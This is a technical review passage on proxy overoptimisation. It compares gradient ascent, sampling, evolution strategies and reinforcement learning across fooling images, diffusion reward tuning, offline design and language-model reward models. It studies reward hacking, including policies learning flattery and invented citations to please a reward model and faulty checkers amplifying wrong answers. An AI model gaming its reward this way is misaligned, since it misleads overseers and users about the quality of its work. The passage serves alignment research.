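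A test this small can show that the effect exists and can have either sign. That refutes both the claim that local search is always worse at equal scores and the claim that sampling perfectly models every optimiser. The test can't establish which sign is typical. The true function was a network trained on noise, and human values presumably have more structure than that. According to one of the other answers, random functions are the wrong setting for studying realistic failures, because in practice the goal depends on a network of causes and a proxy captures only some of them. David Manheim had tried a similar simulation with random polynomials but found nothing useful to say about it. He was unsure whether the approach was at fault or he had given up too early.

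### Proxies trained to match slopes

There appears to be no published replication of the comparison at equal proxy scores, but engineers have studied the effect of gradients in a similar problem, offline optimisation. There, a team has a fixed set of past designs with measured results and can't test new ones during the search. The team fits a proxy to the data, then climbs the proxy towards higher scores.

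Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, prove a limit on the loss. Start two climbs from the same design, one on the true function and one on the proxy, each with m steps of size η. The final true values differ by at most

$$m\,\eta\,L\,(1+\eta\beta)^{m-1}\,\max_x|\nabla W(x)|$$

Here L is the steepest slope of V, and β is the fastest rate at which V's slope can change. At each step, the error's slope pushes the two climbs apart by at most η|∇W|, and the curvature of V can multiply the existing distance between them by up to 1 + ηβ. Their true values differ by at most L times the final distance.

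The size of W doesn't appear in this formula. A proxy that overrates every design by a million points has the same slopes as a perfect one and leads to the same designs. This fits the 2019 reversal, but the formula doesn't explain it quantitatively. If L and β are both 1, 50 steps of size 0.1 give a limit of about 530 times the error's steepest slope, which is too large to be useful for a function that ranges from 0 to 1. Steps of size 0.02 would give a factor of 2.6. The theorem also compares climbing the proxy only with climbing the true function, and doesn't compare either with sampling.

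In practice, nobody can observe the slope of the true value. An engineer can say how good a rocket is, but not how her opinion would change with each of 10,000 features. Hoang and colleagues instead train the proxy to reproduce the difference in value between two designs, which equals the total slope along the line between them. These differences are weaker information than Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen used, because the difference between two distant designs fixes only the average slope between them, and the proxy may still rise and fall steeply along the way. Reward models trained on comparisons have the same limitation.

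The method doesn't always help when data are scarce. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave several methods only the worst 1% of the designs in each of six benchmark datasets. They then recorded the true score of the best of the 128 new designs that each method proposed.

| Task | Gradient ascent on an ordinary proxy | Gradient ascent on a slope-matched proxy |
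|---|---|---|
| Robot body, Ant | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Robot body, D'Kitty | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| DNA binding | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| RNA design 1 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| RNA design 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| RNA design 3 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Slope matching helped on both robot tasks, which have continuous features, but did much worse on the four sequence tasks, which have discrete ones. The score is for the best of 128 designs, so it is weak evidence of how bad the typical design was.

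### Training a network as a case of the same question

Vanessa Kosoy answered Garrabrant with the example of training a neural network, where researchers can measure the true value. Each option is a complete setting of the network's weights. The proxy is how well the network does on the training data, and the true value is how well it does on new data. Classical learning theory suggests that large networks need far more data than they do in practice, and finding the best-fitting network is intractable in the worst case. Yet gradient descent finds networks that do well on both the training data and new data. Kosoy pointed to a proof that, in a simplified three-layer case, gradient descent learns functions resembling those of smaller and smoother networks than the one being trained.

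In this setting, then, local search can optimise a proxy very hard without ruining the true value. One reason may be that the proxy averages over many examples, whose errors partly cancel, so the slope of the proxy's error is small.

Another explanation is the shape of the landscape, but this doesn't by itself give gradient descent any advantage over sampling. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) describes an old view that solutions which work on new data lie in flat valleys, while bad ones lie in sharp ravines. But random sampling is more likely to find a wide valley too. Researchers are still studying whether gradient descent contributes something of its own. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) treats the question theoretically, and *Deep lifts* (2026) is a more recent contribution to the debate.

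### Errors close to every ordinary option

The adversarial examples behind Garrabrant's hunch exist even for classifiers that correctly label nearly all ordinary photographs and most photographs with random noise added. This seems to prove that local search finds a kind of failure that sampling doesn't.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that geometry accounts for most of it. Suppose someone adds independent normal noise of scale s to every feature of an image, and the classifier gets a fraction p of the noisy images wrong. A theorem about the normal distribution, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, then guarantees that at least half of all noisy images lie within a distance

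$$-s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of an error, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee holds for every classifier, provided p is below one half.

If errors occur once in a million draws, half of all draws lie within 4.75s of an error, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical noise vector has length 100s, so the distance to the nearest error is usually less than a twentieth of the distance the noise has already moved the image. If the errors begin beyond a flat boundary, only movement towards the boundary brings the image closer to them, and a random vector has only about 1/√n of its length in that direction, which is also why random steps are inefficient.

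Real classifiers behaved much as this predicts. In one ImageNet example, noise of scale 0.08 made the classifier mislabel the image as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of draws. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the original image, and a gradient search found one at 0.189. The typical noise vector was much longer, at about 31. In a two-dimensional slice through the space of images, the errors found by noise and by gradient search lay in the same connected region.

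An error that is rare under sampling may therefore still be close. If rocket designs had normally distributed features and one in a million were an exploit, half of all designs would be within 4.75 standard deviations of an exploit. But the theorem applies to any set with that probability. The same would be true of excellent designs if they were equally rare, so geometry alone doesn't favour exploits. The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously, and words don't.

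Gradient search can miss a nearby error if no slope leads to it. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for image classifiers that work by making the slope vanish, so that standard gradient searches fail to find errors. The defended classifiers did no better than undefended ones on images with random noise added, so the errors were still there and sampling could still find them.

Protecting a proxy against local search can make sampling more dangerous. A handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes got 27.5% of images right when random pixels were corrupted, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary version. Which search method looks safer may therefore depend on which one the proxy's designers prepared for.

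Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared the errors that sampling and searching find in an image classifier. They used an artificial task with a known true boundary between the classes. With almost unlimited training data, the classifier's errors on ordinary images lay near that boundary, where people also find the images hard, but adversarial search found errors almost everywhere, many of them obvious mistakes.

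This is compatible with the geometric argument, because adding noise and unrestricted gradient search both produce images outside the set that the task normally produces, and the classifier makes the same kind of error on them. When Kindermans and Staats confined the search to that set, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the remaining errors resembled the classifier's ordinary mistakes on difficult images.

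## What do experiments with gradient ascent and evolutionary search show?

An image classifier's confidence is a convenient proxy to study because anyone can see whether a picture that scores highly as a lion looks like one. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used both evolution and gradient ascent to find pictures that a classifier would label with high confidence. They had hoped the pictures would be recognisable, but most were not.

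### Fooling images

The main target was AlexNet, a network trained on the 1.3 million images in the ImageNet collection to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The evolutionary search kept the highest-scoring picture so far for each class. At each step it copied one of these pictures, altered the copy at random and scored it for all 1,000 classes. The copy replaced the stored picture in every class where it scored higher.

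The evolutionary search used two ways of describing a picture. In the first, it altered 196,608 numbers independently, three for each pixel, starting from random noise. In the second, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, so a single change to the network could affect the whole picture, and symmetry and repetition arose easily. Gradient ascent changed the pixels directly, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise and continuing until the classifier's confidence reached 99.99%.

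| Pictures | Median confidence | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved pixel by pixel, 20,000 generations | 21.59% | Mostly static |
| Evolved as patterns, 5,000 generations | 88.11% | Regular patterns, often with one feature of the class |
| Gradient ascent on pixels, 20 example classes | 99.99%, by design | Mostly unrecognisable, unlike either evolved kind |
| Real photographs that AlexNet labels correctly | 86.7% | Ordinary |

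The pattern search produced red stitching on a white background for "baseball" and a grid of buttons for "remote control". A classifier only has to tell classes apart, so a picture can score highly by showing a feature that no other class has, without the rest of the object. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements from these patterns, the classifier's confidence often dropped a little, so the extra copies had been raising the score, much as extra length does with some reward models.

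Evolving single pixels worked poorly on AlexNet, although it still reached 99% confidence for 45 classes. This fits the earlier calculation that random steps in 196,608 dimensions make only about 0.2% as much progress as well-aimed ones. On a handwritten-digit classifier, whose images have only 784 pixels, the same method reached 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. The digit classifier had also learned from a much smaller dataset, which may have made it easier to fool.

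Two evolutionary searches that represented pictures differently found different kinds of exploit, and gradient ascent found a third. The representation therefore mattered at least as much as whether the search used a gradient. All three kinds of exploit had a true value close to zero, so the experiment can't show which method does more harm at a given score.

The results depend heavily on how the pictures are selected. On a website called Picbreeder, people had used the same pattern-making networks to breed pictures, choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. This produced recognisable objects, and in the examples that Nguyen and colleagues give, AlexNet's top label often matches the name the breeder chose. So the pattern search could have reached good pictures, and AlexNet could recognise some of them, but the failures appeared when pictures were selected by AlexNet's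 score instead of by people.

Photographs show a similar contrast. Across 50,000 of them, AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% when its label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong, so choosing the photographs with the highest confidence favours correct labels. This doesn't clearly support Garrabrant's hunch that a proxy is reliable under sampling and unreliable under local search, because the two cases also have different base distributions. Sampling random pixels instead of photographs and keeping the highest-scoring picture would still produce static.

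### Fooling a second classifier

If a fooling image exploits a quirk of one network, another network should not give it the same label. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. About 64% of the patterns evolved against one copy got the same label from the other, but only 6% got more than 99% confidence from both. Only about 20% of labels matched between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design. Most of the extreme scores were therefore specific to one network, but the networks shared some of the errors behind them.

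Evolutionary search could also target the errors that networks share. When the score was the average confidence of three networks, two of them closely related, 4,000 generations produced fooling images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, so these images fooled all three. The ensembles of reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested nine years later had the same weakness.

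Retraining gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling patterns to AlexNet's training data as a separate class, trained a new network and evolved patterns against it. The median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the fooling class, because it had learned to recognise the style of the patterns whether or not they resembled real objects. With the digit classifier, evolution still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining, even though such images made up a quarter of the training data by the end.

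### Image generators tuned to a preference score

Later experiments used proxies closer to human approval. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. Developers can then tune it to score well on a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, did this with a method called DRaFT. It works backwards from the finished picture through the last denoising steps to compute the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to the diffusion model's weights, then changes the weights in the direction that raises the score. Using the gradient made DRaFT more than 200 times faster, on a score for visual appeal, than an earlier reinforcement learning method that used only the scores.

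Clark and colleagues tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one of two preference scores, HPSv2 and PickScore, and then measured HPSv2.

| Training of the generator | HPSv2 score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2695 |
| On HPSv2 | 0.3536 |
| On HPSv2, with prompts from another dataset | 0.3349 |
| On PickScore | 0.2870 |

Changing the prompts preserved 78% of the gain in HPSv2, while training on PickScore produced only 21% of it. Both scores are meant to predict which picture people prefer, so much of the gain from training on HPSv2 probably has little to do with what people like. Some of the difference may reflect real preferences, since Clark and colleagues observed that HPSv2 favours colourful pictures over photorealistic ones, as some people do. But the test was lenient, because the two reward models started from the same pretrained network, and Eisenstein and colleagues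 found that language reward models with a shared pretraining run tend to share errors.

Training on PickScore still raised the HPSv2 score above those of several larger generators. A generator tuned on a mixture of scores drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly almost every time, while the original did so less than half the time. Moderate optimisation of these proxies seems to have produced real improvements.

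When Clark and colleagues maximised the score for visual appeal on 45 animal prompts, the pictures first improved, but with longer training they deteriorated and became nearly identical. Hiding a random 95% of the reward model's internal signals at each step (a technique called dropout) did not prevent this. Another experiment rewarded pictures that a standard compression program would reproduce badly. The generator filled its pictures with fine texture and gave an octopus more than eight arms.

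### Sampling from the generator

A rival approach leaves the generator's weights alone and searches while it makes each picture. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, aim to draw pictures from the distribution

$$p(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{U(x)/\alpha}$$

where π₀ is the original generator's distribution and α controls how strongly the score counts. Their sampler runs several candidate pictures in parallel. At each denoising step it

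1. nudges every candidate in the direction that raises its predicted score,
2. weights the candidates by predicted score and by how plausible the original generator would find the step, and
3. duplicates candidates with high weights and drops those with low ones.

The score counts for almost nothing at first and gains influence as the picture becomes clearer, which Kim and colleagues call tempering.

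One of their tests comes close to the comparison Garrabrant wanted, because both methods reached similar proxy scores. Each method could use the visual-appeal scores of only 1,024 pictures. It fitted a substitute score to these results, searched for pictures that scored well on the substitute, and repeated the cycle. The rival method, SEIKO, tuned the generator's weights by passing gradients through the substitute, with a KL penalty. Each method had two versions, which differed in how they allowed for uncertainty about the substitute.

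| Method | Visual appeal (target) | HPSv2 (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weights, version 1 | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 |
| Tuned weights, version 2 | 6.51 | 0.25 | −1.01 |
| Sampler, version 1 | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 |
| Sampler, version 2 | 6.73 | 0.28 | 1.27 |

ImageReward is a third model of human preference, which neither method optimised. When the two methods scored nearly the same on the target, the sampler's pictures scored far higher on ImageReward than those from the tuned generators. The sampler's pictures were also more varied, while the tuned generators distorted the animals.

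The sampler also uses gradients, in the first of its three steps, so gradients alone do not explain the damage. Without tempering, the sampler overoptimised too, and its ImageReward scores were low even with 32 candidates. In separate tests, generators tuned by reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores, ended up with high target scores and poor held-out scores, much like those tuned by gradients. The damaged systems all had permanent changes to the generator's weights, but the sampler without tempering overoptimised without such a change.

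Kim and colleagues attribute the sampler's success to its target distribution, which stays tied to the original generator. That explanation is probably incomplete. They set α to 0.005 in this test, so if the visual appeal score enters the formula unscaled, a picture that scores one point higher becomes about 10⁸⁷ times more likely relative to its original probability. A sampler that reached this distribution would return almost nothing but the highest-scoring pictures. Theirs used four candidates and 100 denoising steps, so it may have succeeded partly because it stopped far short of that distribution.

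They also compared the sampler with best-of-n, using up to 128 candidates, with PickScore as the target and HPSv2 as the held-out measure. For the same amount of computing, the gradient-guided sampler did better on both measures, and best-of-n gained little beyond a certain point. This fits John Maxwell's expectation that, at equal effort, the best results from a search using gradients would beat those from undirected sampling. However, HPSv2 and PickScore are closely related, and none of these measurements used fresh human judgements.

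Later papers disagree about the cause of overoptimisation in image generators. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes it to both the "brittle gradient signal" of reward models and the tendency of reinforcement learning to concentrate on a few high-scoring kinds of picture. According to *HyperAlign* (2026), reinforcement learning and direct gradients carry the same risks of overoptimisation and lost diversity. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) identifies the search space as a large part of the problem. In its account, a method that works on pixels or on the generator's internal noise can score highly with meaningless noise, whether it samples or maximises. The paper instead searches over an input that normally represents an empty prompt. Its emphasis on the search space agrees with the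 fooling images, where the way a picture was encoded largely determined which exploits a search found.

### Designs from a fixed dataset

Offline design offers a better measure of true value, because researchers can often calculate how good a proposed design is. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared methods on seven tasks. Each method proposed 128 new designs and was judged by the true score of its best one, as in the later tests by Fadhel and colleagues.

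The experiments compared gradient ascent on a network fitted to the data with CMA-ES, a gradient-free evolutionary method that samples around a current best guess and adapts the size and shape of its sampling region. The scores below are averages over eight trials.

| Task | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.054 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.953 |
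| DNA for ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.707 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.465 |
| Robot body, Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 1.214 |
| Robot body, D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.724 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 1.035 | 0.604 |

On the Ant task, gradient ascent's best proposal was much worse than a design already in the data, because the search had found robots that the network wrongly predicted would perform well. CMA-ES did far better on this task on average, but its standard deviation across trials was 0.732, so the size of its lead is very uncertain. CMA-ES failed badly on the fluorescent protein and fell below the best known design on D'Kitty and the hopping robot.

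On a common scale, gradient ascent averaged 0.750 across all seven tasks and CMA-ES averaged 0.674, so avoiding gradients did not make the search safer in general. These averages don't account for how high each method pushed the proxy, so a low score could mean either that the search found exploits or that it barely moved.

Changing the proxy helped more. Trabucco and colleagues trained a network that deliberately gives low scores to whatever gradient ascent finds. During training they repeatedly start from known designs, take 50 uphill steps on the current network, and adjust the network to reduce

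$$\tfrac12\,E_{\text{data}}\big[(U(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\,\big(E_{\text{climbed}}[U(x)]-E_{\text{data}}[U(x)]\big)$$

Here y is a design's measured value. The first term fits the model to the data, and the second lowers the scores of designs reached by gradient ascent and raises those of the known designs. If α is too small, the exploits remain, but if it is too large, every new design scores worse than the old ones, so the search stays where it started.

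Ordinary gradient ascent on this network averaged 0.985, up from 0.750. The search method was unchanged, so the improvement came from the proxy. The change made little difference on the three protein and DNA tasks, and most of the gain came from the other tasks. Averaging the predictions of several ordinary networks reached 0.852.

Trabucco and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the network will not, on average, overrate the designs whose scores it was trained to lower. The guarantee covers gradient ascent runs of about the same length as those in training, but not designs that another search might reach. The digit classifier of Ford and colleagues showed that a defence against one kind of error can make another worse.

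### Averaging over random perturbations

Some evolutionary methods do have a property that should protect them against narrow exploits. An evolution strategy keeps one current setting θ, scores many randomly perturbed copies of it, and moves towards the perturbations that scored well:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{\lambda\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{\lambda}U(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

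Here λ is the number of copies, σ is the size of the perturbations, and each ε is a draw of standard normal noise. On average, this step follows the slope of a smoothed proxy,

$$U_\sigma(\theta)=E[U(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)]$$

which is the mean score of the whole cloud of copies around θ.

Smoothing flattens spikes, as in the earlier calculation for a perturbed design. In one dimension, noise of scale 0.1 reduces a bell-shaped spike of height 2 and width 0.01 to a height of about 0.2, while a hill of height 1 and width 1 only falls to about 0.995. Smoothing therefore moves the proxy's highest point from the spike to the hill.

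Adding too little noise can make a local search more likely to get trapped, because smoothing also widens the spike. Suppose the spike is on the side of the hill, 1 unit from the top. On the original proxy, gradient ascent that starts on the uphill side returns to the spike only if it starts within about 0.04 of it. Smoothing with noise of scale 0.1 turns the spike into a low mound that traps climbs starting up to about 0.2 away. Noise of scale 0.15 removes the trap, and every climb then reaches the hill.

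Smoothing does not remove broad errors in the proxy, such as a reward for length, because it preserves broad peaks whether or not they reflect true value. It also penalises good options that need precision, such as a rocket engine that works only within tight tolerances, because these are narrow peaks too.

Researchers have disagreed about whether evolution strategies differ from gradient ascent. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) argues that they do. Finite-difference methods estimate the slope at one point by making tiny changes and measuring the effect, and the result becomes a worse approximation of the slope as the changes get larger. Evolution strategies don't depend on tiny changes, because they aim to improve the average score of many nearby settings. They therefore favour settings whose neighbours also score well.

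*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) replies that the two updates converge as the number of copies, λ, grows. The finite-difference version subtracts the score of the unperturbed setting from the score of each copy. The updates therefore differ by the unperturbed setting's score multiplied by the average perturbation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√λ.

The two papers are compatible. The proof lets the number of copies grow but keeps the size of the perturbations, σ, fixed, so it describes finite differences over steps of size σ. Both methods amount to gradient ascent when σ is much smaller than the width of the narrowest spike, and both smooth the spike away when σ is much larger.

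*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful use of evolution strategies to tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Most researchers had long assumed that the method could not handle networks this large. The paper presents it as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which currently dominates this stage of training. The method perturbs the model's weights, which limits what smoothing can do about exploits.

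Suppose a language model has learned to answer with one particular string that the reward model overrates. Changing a single character of the string might sharply lower its score. But small changes to the model's weights may leave the string unchanged, so all the perturbed copies score equally well and their average score stays high. The search has then found weights that reliably produce a fragile exploit. Robustness to changes in the weights therefore differs from robustness of the score to changes in the output, and neither guarantees that the output has any true value.

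Image generators provide some evidence that exploits can occupy broad regions of weight space. DRaFT trains only a small set of added weights, which Clark and colleagues multiplied by factors between 0 and 1. As the factor rose, the pictures changed smoothly from the original generator's to the tuned one's. At least along this line between the two sets of weights, the high-scoring generators sit on a gradual slope, so perturbing their weights slightly would probably not have exposed the exploits.

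## Where does reinforcement learning of language models fall between the two?

Reinforcement learning follows a gradient, but the gradient runs through the policy, not through the proxy. Write π_θ for a language model with weights θ, and U(y) for the proxy score of an answer y. The slope of the average score with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta E[U]=E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(U(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

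where b is a baseline, usually the average score of recent answers. The proxy enters only through the scores of sampled answers, so it gives no indication of how to change an answer to raise its score, which is the information gradient ascent on a picture or a rocket design relies on.

Until the policy samples an exploit, reinforcement learning is nearly as undirected as best-of-n. A run that draws 256 answers at each of 300 steps draws 76,800 in total. If training doesn't change the rate, the run has about a 7% chance of sampling an exploit that occurs once in a million answers. The methods differ once they have sampled one. Best-of-n may return the exploit, but its next search starts from the same base distribution. Reinforcement learning makes the exploit more likely, so later batches contain more copies, and each copy strengthens the next update.

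Training can also reach exploits that the original policy would almost never produce. Suppose a reward model gives an extra point to answers that open with a compliment, and two more if they also cite an invented source. One answer in 1,000 opens with a compliment, and one in 1,000 of those also cites an invented source. Best-of-n needs about 700,000 draws for an even chance of finding the combination. A policy in training will soon learn to open nearly every answer with a compliment, and the combination then turns up about once in 1,000 draws. This works only because the compliment is rewarded by itself. If only the combination were rewarded, training would depend on sampling the same one-in-a-million answer.

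Wahi makes a related point about support, the set of outputs with a probability above zero. A language model normally gives every finite text some probability, so training adds nothing to its support. But training makes some text that was too unlikely to sample in practice likely enough to appear in ordinary sampling, and it can do so on many prompts at once.

### A large reward model in place of people

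Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurements of how best-of-n and reinforcement learning overoptimise. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, as the true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, using both best-of-n and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy.

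With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The α term describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation sets in. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. For example, if best-of-n peaked at 4 nats (about 150 samples), the gold score would return to its starting level at 16 nats (about 24 million samples).

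The researchers chose both formulas by trial and error. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before running the experiment with 60,000 samples (about 10 nats), and it predicted the result well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level, but it didn't overoptimise sooner. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

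These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, the path can be erratic, as it was for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
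| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model ranks the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge, so the gold score has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues add that the difference between real people and a reward model may be larger than the difference between two reward models.

### Equal divergence and equal score

Improving the gold score took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, and so did overoptimisation. Best-of-n's divergence grows roughly with log n, while that of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

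An identity for KL divergence explains how this can happen. For any one prompt, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{KL}(\pi_U\,\|\,\pi_{0,U})+E_{u\sim\pi_U}\big[D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid u)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid u))\big]$$

Here π_U is the distribution of proxy scores under π. The first part measures how far the scores have moved. The second measures how much the relative probabilities of answers with the same score have changed. Best-of-n selects by score alone, so its second part is zero, whereas reinforcement learning can change both parts.

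Suppose the original policy begins its answers in 1,000 equally common ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true value. If training settles on one of them, the KL divergence from the original policy rises by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Small changes also add up over a long text. A shift of 0.05 nats at each of 200 tokens comes to 10 nats, about as much as choosing the best of 60,000 answers.

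The answer to Garrabrant's question also lies in the second part. If two searches produce the same distribution of proxy scores, any difference in true value must come from a different mixture of answers at each score. KL divergence measures how much the mixture changes, but not whether it shifts towards exploits, towards good answers or neither.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. This is Garrabrant's comparison, with reinforcement learning in place of gradient ascent. Reinforcement learning did worse at first, needing a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it later reached a higher peak. So neither method was safer throughout, and most of reinforcement learning's extra divergence seems to have made little difference to the gold score. The result comes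 from one family of models and mostly default PPO settings.

In this experiment, a KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy could reach at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

Later work has confirmed part of this picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They offer a simple explanation for the early part of the curve, where the gold score rises with the square root of the divergence. The best of n draws from a normal distribution averages about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and log n is within one nat of best-of-n's divergence. They also prove a limit set by the amount of preference data.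 If the true values of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy with divergence K that learns from M comparisons can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A law of this shape fitted their experiments closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. It implies poor returns on data. Ignoring p, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

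The theorem limits the best achievable gain, so it allows either a plateau or a fall beyond the limit. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with best-of-n and with policy tilting, which reweights the base distribution according to the proxy score. Tilting gives the optimal distribution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but gradient training may not reach it.

### When training filters and when it amplifies

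The policy that maximises the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y)e^(U(y)/β), the same form that Kim and colleagues' image sampler aims for. Two answers with the same score keep their original relative probabilities, so this ideal form of reinforcement learning is a filter, like best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues designed Best-of-Poisson to approximate the same distribution by sampling alone. If training reached this optimum, it would exactly fit Garrabrant's picture of optimisation as drawing samples and keeping the best.

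*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines why real training departs from filtering the original model's answers. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program accepts or rejects each answer. Some earlier studies of faulty checkers found that a trained model gives much the same wrong answers as the original, as filtering would. Others found that training greatly amplified exploits that were rare at the start.

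One proposed explanation is that the policy uses the same weights for every prompt. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, the update makes that answer more likely on other prompts too, and a rejection makes it less likely everywhere. Roughly, the wrong answer becomes more common if the share of prompts on which the checker accepts it is higher than the policy's overall pass rate. Prompts where the policy often gives the wrong answer count for more in that share. The pass rate rises during training, so an exploit can become more common early on and less common later.

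The researchers tested this on a small transformer that answers 64 multiplication problems with two-digit numbers, which let them calculate the probability of every answer. On each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one, so its error rate stayed the same while they varied how many problems shared a wrong answer. Before training, an accepted answer was wrong about 13% of the time. After training, this fell to 2.5% if every problem had its own wrong answer, but rose to 16% if all 64 shared one. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. When the researchers gave each problem its own weights, sharing made no difference.

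The 16% figure is an average of ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so by itself it is weak evidence of amplification. When the learning rate was three times as high, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. At very high learning rates, training amplified even wrong answers specific to a single problem. More widely accepted exploits consistently do better, but the point at which they start to grow depends on the learning rate.

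Training also differs from filtering in a second way, even with separate weights. If the checker accepts two answers to the same prompt, plain gradient training increases the probability of the more common answer relative to the other. If their probabilities are π₁ and π₂ and the pass rate is V, log(π₁/π₂) changes at a rate proportional to (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V). This works against a rare exploit on prompts where right answers are common. On a prompt that the policy hardly ever solves, the exploit may be more common than the right answer, and training then favours the exploit.

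These results suggest that training gives some protection against surprising maxima that work on only one prompt, since it can make them rarer than sampling would. The danger lies in exploits that work on almost every prompt, such as the long answers and lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

### Predicting the first exploit

If an exploit has to be sampled and rewarded before it can spread, a developer might be able to predict which one will spread first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define an exploit's exposure as the expected number of times it earns a reward in one training step:

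$$\text{exposure}=N\times\text{rate at which the policy produces it}\times\text{rate at which the judge accepts it}$$

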